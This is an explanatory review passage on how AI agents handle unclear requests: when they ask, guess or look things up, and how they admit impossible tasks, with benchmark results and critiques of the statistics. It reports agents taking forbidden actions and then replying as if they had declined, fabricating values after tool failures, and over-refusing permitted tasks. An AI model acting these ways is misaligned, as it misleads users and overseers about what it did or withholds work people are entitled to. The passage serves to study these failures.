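The leading models now score close to what the spring models scored with full information, but today's models could probably do better if nothing were missing. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose software tasks are fully specified, and at 57.0% on HiL-Bench. Only part of that gap comes from missing information, because the tasks and the software around the model also differ.

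Allowing three attempts can also overstate how often an assistant will succeed for a user, who will normally run it once. If a model solves 79.7% of tasks at least once in three tries, its success rate on a single try could be as high as 79.7%, if it always solves the same tasks, or as low as 41%, if it is equally likely to solve every task.

The product built around a model can matter as much as the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code solved 3%, compared with 29% and 27% for the same models in the original setup. Some of these products discourage questions once the agent has started writing code, which is when most of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks become apparent. After the researchers rewrote the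 instructions and added the ask_human tool, Codex solved 53% but Claude Code only 15%.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, tested whether models that reason at length before acting spot more gaps, using 419 programming problems. Annotators deleted one to three details from each problem and recorded the question that would recover each detail. In each of up to six rounds, the model could either ask one question or write the code. If its question matched a recorded one, a judge supplied the deleted detail. The average problem needed 1.65 questions.

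| Model | Thinking | Questions per problem | Solved with details deleted, questions allowed | Solved with full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | On | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Off | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

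Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model with results both with and without thinking. With thinking on, it did slightly better on full requirements but worse on incomplete ones, and it asked slightly fewer questions. Fang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps more with complete requirements than with clarification.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. Every score for full requirements is a multiple of 1/80 after rounding, which suggests that the researchers ran 80 problems in that condition rather than 419. If so, Claude's rise from 48.8% to 50.0% is one extra problem. The fall on incomplete requirements is about 16 problems out of 419, which could also be chance. The results do show that thinking didn't make this model ask more.

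The researchers score the questions themselves with a measure called the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR). If the model asks $n$ questions, the problem has $K$ gaps, and $h_i$ is 1 when question $i$ hits a new gap and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}$$

TKQR gives full credit for a useful first question, 0.63 for a useful second one and 0.5 for a useful third. It rewards asking early but doesn't penalise stopping early, so a model that asks one good question about a problem with three gaps and then writes its code scores a perfect 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best score, 0.30, and Claude got 0.12 with thinking on or off.

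Gemini 2.5 Flash found the missing piece of information in 27% of the problems that lacked one, and found both pieces in 8% of those that lacked two. If it had a 27% chance of finding each piece independently, it would find both about 7% of the time, so the second piece may be no harder to notice than the first. Fang and colleagues instead treat the drop as a sign that models struggle with several missing pieces at once.

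Some of the deleted details could be inferred from the rest of the problem, which makes the models look worse at noticing gaps than they are. In one published example, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards and handles at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. Annotators deleted the sentence stating that the stack always has a card to remove, but this follows from the numbers, so there was nothing to ask. The model failed because it started with an empty stack, although the problem still described the 100 cards. In another example, annotators deleted a sample answer but left the instruction to find the shortest palindrome, and the model printed one that wasn't the shortest. Both are ordinary coding mistakes that the benchmark counts as missed questions. HiL-Bench guards against this better because it drops tasks that agents can solve without asking.

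### Asking the user or looking it up

After noticing that information is missing, the assistant has to decide where to find it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) recommends asking the user about goals and preferences and using tools to check facts. In one of its examples, an agent rightly asks about the user's preference but also asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) puts much the same rule in the prompt of a model that decides whether to ask, and limits the model to one short question with no repeats.

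However, an assistant can sometimes look up a user's preferences instead of asking. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an in-car assistant with 58 tools, 19 rules and a simulated driver. In one case, the driver asks to change the destination to Paris, which can be reached by several routes. If the driver's stored preferences include "always wants the fastest route", the assistant should propose the fastest one. If they don't include a route preference, it should ask. The assistant fails the task if it asks an unnecessary question, because that would distract the driver. It also fails if it takes a wrong action, even if it corrects the mistake later.

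CAR-bench includes 50 tasks with unclear requests and runs each three times. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of them but all three times on only 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved 68% at least once, and it had the highest share solved all three times, 46%. On the 100 ordinary tasks, GPT-5 succeeded all three times on 66%, so the unclear requests made it much less reliable. The simulated drivers caused a few of the failures. In a separate check with five runs per task, GPT-5 failed four of the 50 tasks solely because of the drivers' mistakes.

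Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they analysed on these tasks to premature actions. These include both guessing and asking the driver before looking up the available information, and the figure doesn't show which was more common. GPT-5 used its reasoning mode throughout, and they found that reasoning reduced several other kinds of error but not premature actions.

Phone assistants may ask too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) labels each missing detail as recoverable from the user's history or known only to the user. By default, the best assistant asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user knew.

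Asking more often isn't enough if the assistant hasn't read the request carefully. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents do computer tasks for simulated users with different habits, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked one in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, 53% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

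### One question or several

Agents also differ in whether they ask their questions together or one at a time. On ClarEval, GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions into one message, such as asking for both the data type and the sort order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the data type and waited for an answer before identifying that it also needed the sort order. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints, at turn 1.5 on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, at turn 2.4.

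The average turn is misleading on its own because it includes only the constraints an agent recovered. The coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, had an average turn of 1.6 but recovered just 40% of the constraints. Li and colleagues also calculate an efficiency-adjusted recall, which discounts constraints recovered in later turns the same way TKQR does and gives no credit for those never recovered. GPT-5-Coder scores about 0.72, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.37 and Aider 0.29.

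On HiL-Bench, a message with several questions gets at most one answer, and ClarifyCodeBench's prompt forbids such messages. An agent trained on either benchmark could learn to ask its questions one at a time, even when the user would rather answer them all at once. However, an assistant can only group questions about information it already knows is missing, and in long tasks many gaps appear later.

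### Using the reply

Asking a good question helps only if the agent acts on the answer. In HiL-Bench's original results, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about the same share of tasks (21% and 20%), although Gemini's Ask-F1 was higher (43%, against 30% for GLM). According to Scale Labs, Gemini obtained more of the missing information, but GLM was better at using the answers to complete tasks.

PersonaCUABench tracks whether agents that ask about an omitted requirement go on to meet it. They did so in only 10 of 33 cases on information tasks, and in 14 of 20 on tasks that required an action, such as changing something on a website. Some of the failures are due to the simulated user, whose answers conflicted with the task 9% of the time. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

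Real users also give poor answers, which most benchmarks leave out. HiL-Bench's ask_human tool returns either the exact answer or nothing useful. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which covers planning problems such as how to use limited capacity, pairs each incomplete description with six kinds of feedback: complete, partial, uncertain, wrongly retrieved, conflicting and unavailable. For example, a user might quote last year's capacity figure when current records show a different one. The assistant then has to check the figure or ask again before it can safely proceed.

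## Which questions are worth asking

When a request leaves out a detail, the assistant's question is worth asking only if some plausible answer would change what the assistant does. If both of Mr Becker's addresses deliver to the same inbox, the school assistant doesn't need to know which one the user has in mind. Even when the answer could matter, the question may not be worth asking, because replying takes up the user's time and the assistant's best guess might have been right anyway.

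### Weighing a question against a guess

A simple rule compares these costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess, $c$ the cost of asking and $a$ the chance that the user gives a usable reply. Going ahead on the guess costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking costs $c$, and without a usable reply the assistant has to guess after all, which adds $(1-a)(1-p)L$ on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

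$$a(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose a wrong guess would waste $L = 30$ minutes, a question takes $c = 2$ minutes of the user's time, and the user always gives a usable reply ($a = 1$). If the guess is 90% likely to be right, asking saves three minutes on average, more than the two it takes, so the assistant should ask. At 95%, asking saves only a minute and a half, so the assistant should go ahead with its guess. The break-even probability is $p = 1 - c/(aL)$, or about 93%. If the user gives a usable reply only half the time ($a = 0.5$), it falls to about 87%, so the assistant should no longer ask at 90%.

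This way of thinking is older than language models. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* credits Eric Horvitz with arguing in 1999 that software should weigh costs and probabilities when deciding whether to act or involve the user.

The rule depends on a good estimate of $p$. An assistant that believes its guess is 95% safe when the true figure is 80% expects to lose a minute and a half by going ahead, but loses six minutes on average. Irreversible acts make this problem worse. If a mistake lost 50 hours instead of 30 minutes, the break-even point would be 99.93%, and an assistant is unlikely to know its own error rate that precisely. Before it sends a disciplinary letter that could reach the wrong family, it should just confirm the address.

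The rule also leaves out delay, which can matter more than the two minutes of typing if the user is away for an hour. It compares only asking and guessing, although the assistant may be able to look the answer up. The assistant could also proceed and state its assumption, which lowers $L$ because the user can catch a mistake early. Finally, the rule treats each question separately, but two missing facts may matter only in combination, and the user may have limited attention for several questions.

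### Facts that change the plan

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide (November 2026), has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and some incomplete records. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts but answers only specific questions, so asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

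Planning problems have the advantage that a solver can calculate what each missing fact is worth. A plan's loss $\ell$ is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss of plan $x$ if the records are right as they stand and $\ell_1(x)$ its loss if the missing fact holds. The value of the fact, which the researchers call its *regret*, is

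$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\ \ell_1(x)\}$$

The regret from not knowing a fact is the worst-case loss of the safest plan available to an agent that doesn't know it. If the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, the regret is zero and asking cannot improve the decision.

In one task, the agent plans a morning's rides for two vehicles. The records say Vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without that deadline. Tang and colleagues call such a harmless lookalike a "twin". A fact can also lower the best possible profit without changing the best decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup cuts that profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

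The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The regret for vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records and 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. For an unrecorded 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from zero with only the records to 0.141 with all the other facts.

The table shows what four models learned before they submitted their first plan.

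| Model | Questions per task | Learned facts that change the plan | Learned twins | First plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so missing information caused most of the failures. The three models that asked regularly learned slightly more of the facts that mattered (39–52%) than of the twins (32–41%). This difference disappeared on the 17 large tasks with exact labels, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

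The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the labels rely on hindsight. Vehicle 2's deadline doesn't affect the plan only because it is 10:40. An earlier deadline might have changed the plan, and the agent can't know the deadline until it asks. Even an ideal agent would therefore learn some twins. It could still choose questions better than at random, for example by drafting a plan first and asking about the limits that the draft only just meets.

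The agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which reduced the need for questions. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 on the last. If someone checks a plan before it is carried out, a wrong guess may only require a revision, so $L$ is smaller and fewer questions are worthwhile. Here, though, the agents were told that their first plan would be carried out.

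### How people reply

To see how real people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model given ordinary instructions left the fact out 7% of the time.

In some benchmarks, such as HiL-Bench, simulated users give exact answers. This effectively sets $a$ close to 1 and may make asking questions and recovering from mistakes look easier than they are.

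In this study, however, the simulated operator was not easier than people in every respect. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of runs with the simulated operator and 32.9% of sessions with people. Its last plan was unworkable in 6.1% and 7.6%, respectively. The average final losses, 0.085 with the simulated operator and 0.117 with people, are too close to tell apart with this many tasks. The participants were also playing a role from written notes. A real dispatcher who needs the routes by eight o'clock might explain more or be too busy to explain anything.

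For the main tests, the researchers used a second simulated operator tuned to the human replies. It withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, and roughly 1% of its answers about single facts were wrong or invented.

### Comparing the programs an answer would produce

When writing code, an assistant can check whether the answer to a question would matter before asking it. It can write the program both ways and run both versions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method and tests it on ClarifyCodeBench.

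A model first lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops any that don't concern what the program must do and any that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. If the question is whether to keep duplicates in a list, for example, the two groups will give different outputs for the list 3, 3, 5. The model keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. Requiring this agreement prevents a bug in a single program from being mistaken for a real difference. The model then asks up to five of the questions it kept, one at a time, skipping any that earlier replies have answered.

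The check shows that an answer could change the program, but not how likely the less obvious answer is or how serious a wrong guess would be, so a question about an input that nobody will enter can pass.

The next table averages the results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Precision and recall mean much the same here as in HiL-Bench's Ask-F1.

| When the assistant asks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
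|---|---|---|---|
| When the model itself decides to | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| After a second agent reviews the decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| When programs written from the same request disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| When CONTRA selects a question | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The third method also runs programs, but it has low precision because programs written from a clear request can still disagree when one of them has a bug. CONTRA partly avoids this by tying each comparison to a specific question.

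Much of CONTRA's lead comes from not asking for things the user has already said, and less of it comes from the program comparison. With GPT-5-mini, removing the program comparison lowered F1 from 35.4% to 32.6%. Removing the check for questions that the request already answers lowered it to 29.1%, and removing the step that picks the next question based on earlier replies lowered it to 26.7%.

Asking better questions improved the finished code only slightly. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found 37% of the recorded questions, compared with 15% when the model chose its own questions, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. All the published pass rates are multiples of 1/328, which suggests that Fang and colleagues ran 328 of the 419 problems here. If so, CONTRA solved seven more problems than the model did with its own questions, and two more than the next best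 method. Many of the recorded questions may not have been worth asking, because the model's default guess would have passed the tests anyway.

Fang and colleagues also built a version for Claude Code that lets the agent finish, then lists the choices the agent made where the request didn't specify what to do. On 40 small changes to Python projects, the agent's own report omitted 116 of the 262 choices listed. With this version, the agent stated what the request had left open for 60% of the choices in its final reply, up from 4%. The list helps if the user reads it and can still undo the change, and it takes less attention than a series of questions.

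### Questions the user can answer

A question about something important is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both which information matters to a task and whether users can provide it. They took 500 real reports of software problems, removed different kinds of information from them, and ran a coding agent on 700 of the resulting versions. The agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

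Vijayvargiya and colleagues then estimated how strongly each kind of information predicted success. Details of the error, such as a message or a record of where the program crashed, were the strongest predictor, followed by details of how to write the fix and then a description of the correct behaviour. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the researchers treat this order as a trend and not a firm ranking.

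The paper also argues that the information people most often leave out is not the most valuable. This is less certain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text says that expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the unclear reports and error details from 33%, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error details are both the most often missing and the most useful to ask about, so the argument largely fails.

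To find out which questions users could answer, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete reports. A question counted as answerable if its answer was missing from the incomplete report but present in the original. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run:

| Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace (the record of where the program crashed) | What is the middleware execution order? |
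| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Run this test and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

These are tendencies, and the differences between the two groups were small. People may also know details they left out of their original report, such as their Python version.

Even so, the figures suggest that $a$ can be low. In a later test on 250 reports, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. With the 30-minute and two-minute times from the earlier example, an $a$ of 0.37 would lower the break-even point to 82%, so the assistant should go ahead on a guess that is 90% likely to be right.

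After a while, asking more questions stopped helping, and users could answer a smaller share of them. In the same test, the coding agent solved 22.4% of the tasks with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. When GPT-5 asked the questions, 5.1 per task, the agent solved 35.6%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to ask good questions reached 36.8% with 3.0 questions per task. The difference is only three tasks, so the two models did about equally well, but the smaller one asked about 40% fewer questions. Error details were the subject of 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

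A simulated user answered all the questions in one batch before the coding began, so the study doesn't cover gaps that appear later. It also provides little evidence about what people will tolerate. Three requests for copied text may take longer to answer than five quick choices.

### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once, so a question from one agent can delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* extends its analysis of whether to search or ask to this case. In each period, the person answers at most one question, and an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. Each search and each period of delay carries a penalty.

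An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the missing detail is in the records and a 50% chance that the person is available in any period. With the costs in one of the paper's examples, the agent should search first if it has nothing else to do, but ask at once if it has one unit of work left, because it can work while it waits. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the total cost is lower than if the agent had searched first. Asking few questions is therefore not always a sign of a well-designed agent.

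Also, no score based on each task alone can put the questions in the right order. In another example, task A is urgent, but the records probably contain its missing detail. Task B is less urgent, and the records probably don't help. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, they should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C.

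Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so the researchers estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and add up these delays. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's plans were on average 0.07% worse than the best possible plan. Always asking was 31% worse, and searching once before asking was 43% worse.

The researchers then had agents running GPT-6.1 Sol handle purchases in sets of four. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit that a scripted manager hadn't stated. The agent could ask the manager for the limit or search the records, which might contain it among outdated drafts and documents for other purchases. Compared with a method that ignored the other tasks, the researchers' method saved the most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was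 expensive. The saving there averaged 11% over ten sets, but it varied too much between sets for ten to establish it. The researchers' model predicts 9% for the same setting. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the method did no better than always asking.

The agents made no mistakes in these runs, recognising all 91 successful searches and rejecting all 276 batches of documents that lacked the limit. The case study therefore tests when agents ask questions, but provides little evidence about how they cope with misleading records. Agents in the model also cannot act on a guess, which is the main alternative to asking in the simple rule. An assistant with that option would need to weigh guessing against searching and asking.

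### Questions in everyday use

Unclear requests cause trouble in a large share of ordinary conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. It found friction, meaning something that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. In another 18.8%, the only source of friction was an underspecified request. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all the conversations.

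The 30% figure doesn't show how often a question would have helped. The researchers also count back-and-forth clarification as friction, so some of these conversations may already include a question, and the paper doesn't report how often Claude asked one. A language model labelled the conversations, and for privacy reasons Shao and colleagues couldn't check its labels against the Claude.ai conversations. They had first refined its instructions on ten public conversations per category until its labels matched their own.

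In about half of the conversations with friction, users corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing, and 62% of those conversations ended productively. A short correction may therefore often be enough to fix a wrong guess in a chat, which is a reason to ask less there than in a long task. But users' requests scored only 21% higher for specificity on high-stakes tasks than on tasks with no lasting consequences, so guesses may not be much safer where mistakes matter most.

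For longer tasks, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This fits the rule, since a wrong guess early in a complex task can waste more work, but complex tasks also have more points where a question could arise. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often Claude asks.

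Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and another 12% of stops were to request passwords or other access. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, users were probably answering questions that Claude should have asked, but the category doesn't separate missing context from ordinary mistakes.

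## Admitting that a request cannot be met

Some requests can't be met whatever the user adds, such as the one for Tom Becker's maths grade. A missing tool is only one possible obstacle, and each obstacle calls for a different reply:

| Obstacle | Example | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | The user wants Tom's maths grade, but the only tool returns IDs | Name what the assistant lacks |
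| A tool that fails | The ID lookup times out on every try | Report the failure and suggest trying later |
| A question with no answer | "What grade will Tom get next summer?" | Say that nobody knows yet |
| A false premise | "Why did Tom leave Northgate School?", when he is still there | Correct the mistake |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give Tom different dates of birth | Show both and let the user decide |

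An assistant can notice a missing tool by reading its tool list before it acts. It finds out about a broken tool or conflicting records only after calling a tool, and by then it may already have changed something.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back for good reasons or just do so often. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as flight bookings, shop orders and file systems. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but one difference makes it wrong to go ahead with the second. In one pair, the first request is for the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291. The second leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes.

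The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent completes the first task and does not act on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails one task in every pair, so it scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ passes both tasks with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

About half the pairs ask the agent to change something, such as a booking, and the rest ask for information. For change requests, a script checks which tools the agent called, and GPT-5.4 judges from the final reply whether the agent held back. The agent passes only if both checks give the right result. For information requests, only the reply counts. On replies that people also labelled, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority label 97% of the time.

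The table gives the average paired accuracy of the 17 models in each of the eight scenarios.

| Scenario | Example of a task where the agent should hold back | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Send a Slack message, with only email tools | 67% |
| Failing tool | A step that the task can't do without always returns an error | 56% |
| Risk found on the way | Clean up a folder whose files turn out to be tagged "do not delete" | 55% |
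| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record" without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the company Slack channel | 36% |
| Contradictory request | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |

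Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 59.5%, in a statistical tie with Claude Opus 4.7. The average model scored 45.7%. It succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where it should have acted, but only 59.1% of those where it should have held back. If those successes were unrelated, models would pass both halves of a pair about 48% of the time, which is close to their actual rate. So a model's success at a task does little to predict whether it will stop when the same task goes wrong.

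| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

The two leading models make different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely holds back on a good request, but it goes ahead with about a third of the bad ones or stops without saying why. Claude Opus 4.7 is the only model that is better at holding back than at acting, but it also holds back on about 19% of the tasks it should simply do.

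Some of Liu and colleagues' extra runs scored above 60%, although they write that no model does. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.1% when they ran it in different agent software. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.1% to 62.9% when they told it to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. The same instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7 from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it then held back on 41% of the tasks it should have done. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a general readiness to act, which a developer can adjust, as well as a failure to see problems.

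Each model ran each task once in the main experiment, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The models date from 2024 to spring 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The results also lack a human score for comparison.

### Seeing a problem and carrying on

In three of the scenarios (failing tools, conflicting evidence and risks found during the task), the agent can discover the problem only from a tool's result. The researchers looked for that result in 1,637 runs. The agents correctly held back in 62.6% of them. In 27.6%, the warning appeared in a result but the agent went ahead anyway. In 8.6%, the agent never came across the warning, and in 1.2% it acted before it could have seen it.

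In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the warning. But a model can receive a warning without recognising it as one, so this figure does not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is compliance rather than awareness. Only some of the published cases clearly support that conclusion. In one, GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and embargoed, then decided to write "an internal-style brief analysis" and revealed the contents.

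Another published case looks more like a failure to notice a conflict in the data, or perhaps a reasonable judgement that there was none. A wellness assistant had to say where the user was during two heart-rate peaks. The location log put the user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which the researchers call implausible for a pedestrian. None of the models they examined objected, and some suggested that the user was "likely in transit". The log implies a speed of about 42 km/h, which is ordinary for a car. Such cases are probably uncommon, since human annotators rated at least 92% of the pairs they checked as well designed. Still, disagreement about what counts as a conflict may be one reason this scenario has the lowest score.

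### Acting first and declining afterwards

A user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven of the models cancelled the flight before explaining that the contradiction kept them from booking the new one, which left the user with no flight.

Liu and colleagues use the term "post-hoc abstention" for runs in which the agent takes the forbidden action but its final reply reads as if it had held back. They found this in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back. Of the 115, 98 were on tasks that asked for a change, about 4.4% of the runs on those tasks. The rate on those tasks was highest for GPT-5.1 (10.1%) and GPT-5.2 (8.6%). In one case, both models noted that a required verification tool was missing and then made a $500 transfer anyway.

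Post-hoc abstention is worse than an ordinary mistake because a user or monitor that reads only the reply may miss that anything happened.

The flight case is a real failure, but some of the 98 may not be, because the scoring may also put good behaviour in this category. In one high-stakes task, the user asks the agent to write a text file, copy it to an archive folder and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. According to the paper, the agent should do the safe steps and refuse the deletion. But the script fails any agent that calls a tool on the task's list of critical actions, and by the published rule that list includes the copying tool. An agent that did what the paper recommends would therefore count as having acted first and declined afterwards.

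Agents can also stop without explaining why. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back, they neither took the critical action nor flagged a problem. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the user learns nothing from them. Giving half credit for them hardly changes the ranking.

A harmless outcome does not prove that a model used good judgement. One task was to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B all tried to send the money, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33.

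### Why missing tools look easy here

Missing tools were the easiest scenario in AgentAbstain, but the 2024 models tested on When2Call almost never said that they lacked a suitable tool. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, because AgentAbstain scores a clarifying question and an admission of inability the same, while When2Call marks a clarifying question as a mistake when the request cannot be met.

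AgentAbstain's rule counts asking a question as a correct response to an impossible request. Under that rule, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on When2Call's impossible requests would rise from 6% to 56%, because it responded to about half of them with a question. Llama 3.1 70B's score would rise only from 4% to 13%, because it usually called a tool.

The models are also newer. GPT-4o, the only 2024 model from a leading lab in the comparison, had a paired accuracy of 38% on missing tools, compared with 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

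The published examples also make the missing tool easier to spot than in When2Call, where the agent has to work out that a tool on a related subject can't do the job. In one task, the user tells the agent to verify that disaster supplies are available before requesting them, but the researchers removed the verification tool. The agent only has to compare an explicit instruction with its tool list. Gemini 3 Flash still failed the task. It called no tools, made up the stock levels (including 1,200 units of bottled water) and reported a submission number that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options.

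The overall score also treats questions and refusals as the same outcome, so it doesn't measure whether an agent chose the right one. An agent passes if it says "I can't do that" when the user forgot to name a patient, or if it asks "Which channel?" when it has no way to send Slack messages. Only the missing-tool and failing-tool scenarios, 68 of the 263 pairs, clearly require the agent to admit that it can't do the task. The others mostly call for a question, a warning or a request for confirmation.

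### When a tool fails without saying so

A tool can fail openly, with an error message, or return something that looks like a normal result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and forced it to call the tool. Every call, including any retries, returned an unusable result.

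They sorted the replies into four types:

- An **honest report** says that the tool's result was unusable.
- An **unfaithful refusal** gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool exists for exactly that purpose.
- A **hedged** reply gives a value with a warning.
- A **fabrication** gives a value with no warning.

The researchers count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Under a typical developer's prompt, 14.1% of the replies to 688 requests were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

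| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", but out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "OK", but a garbled value such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| "OK", but "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

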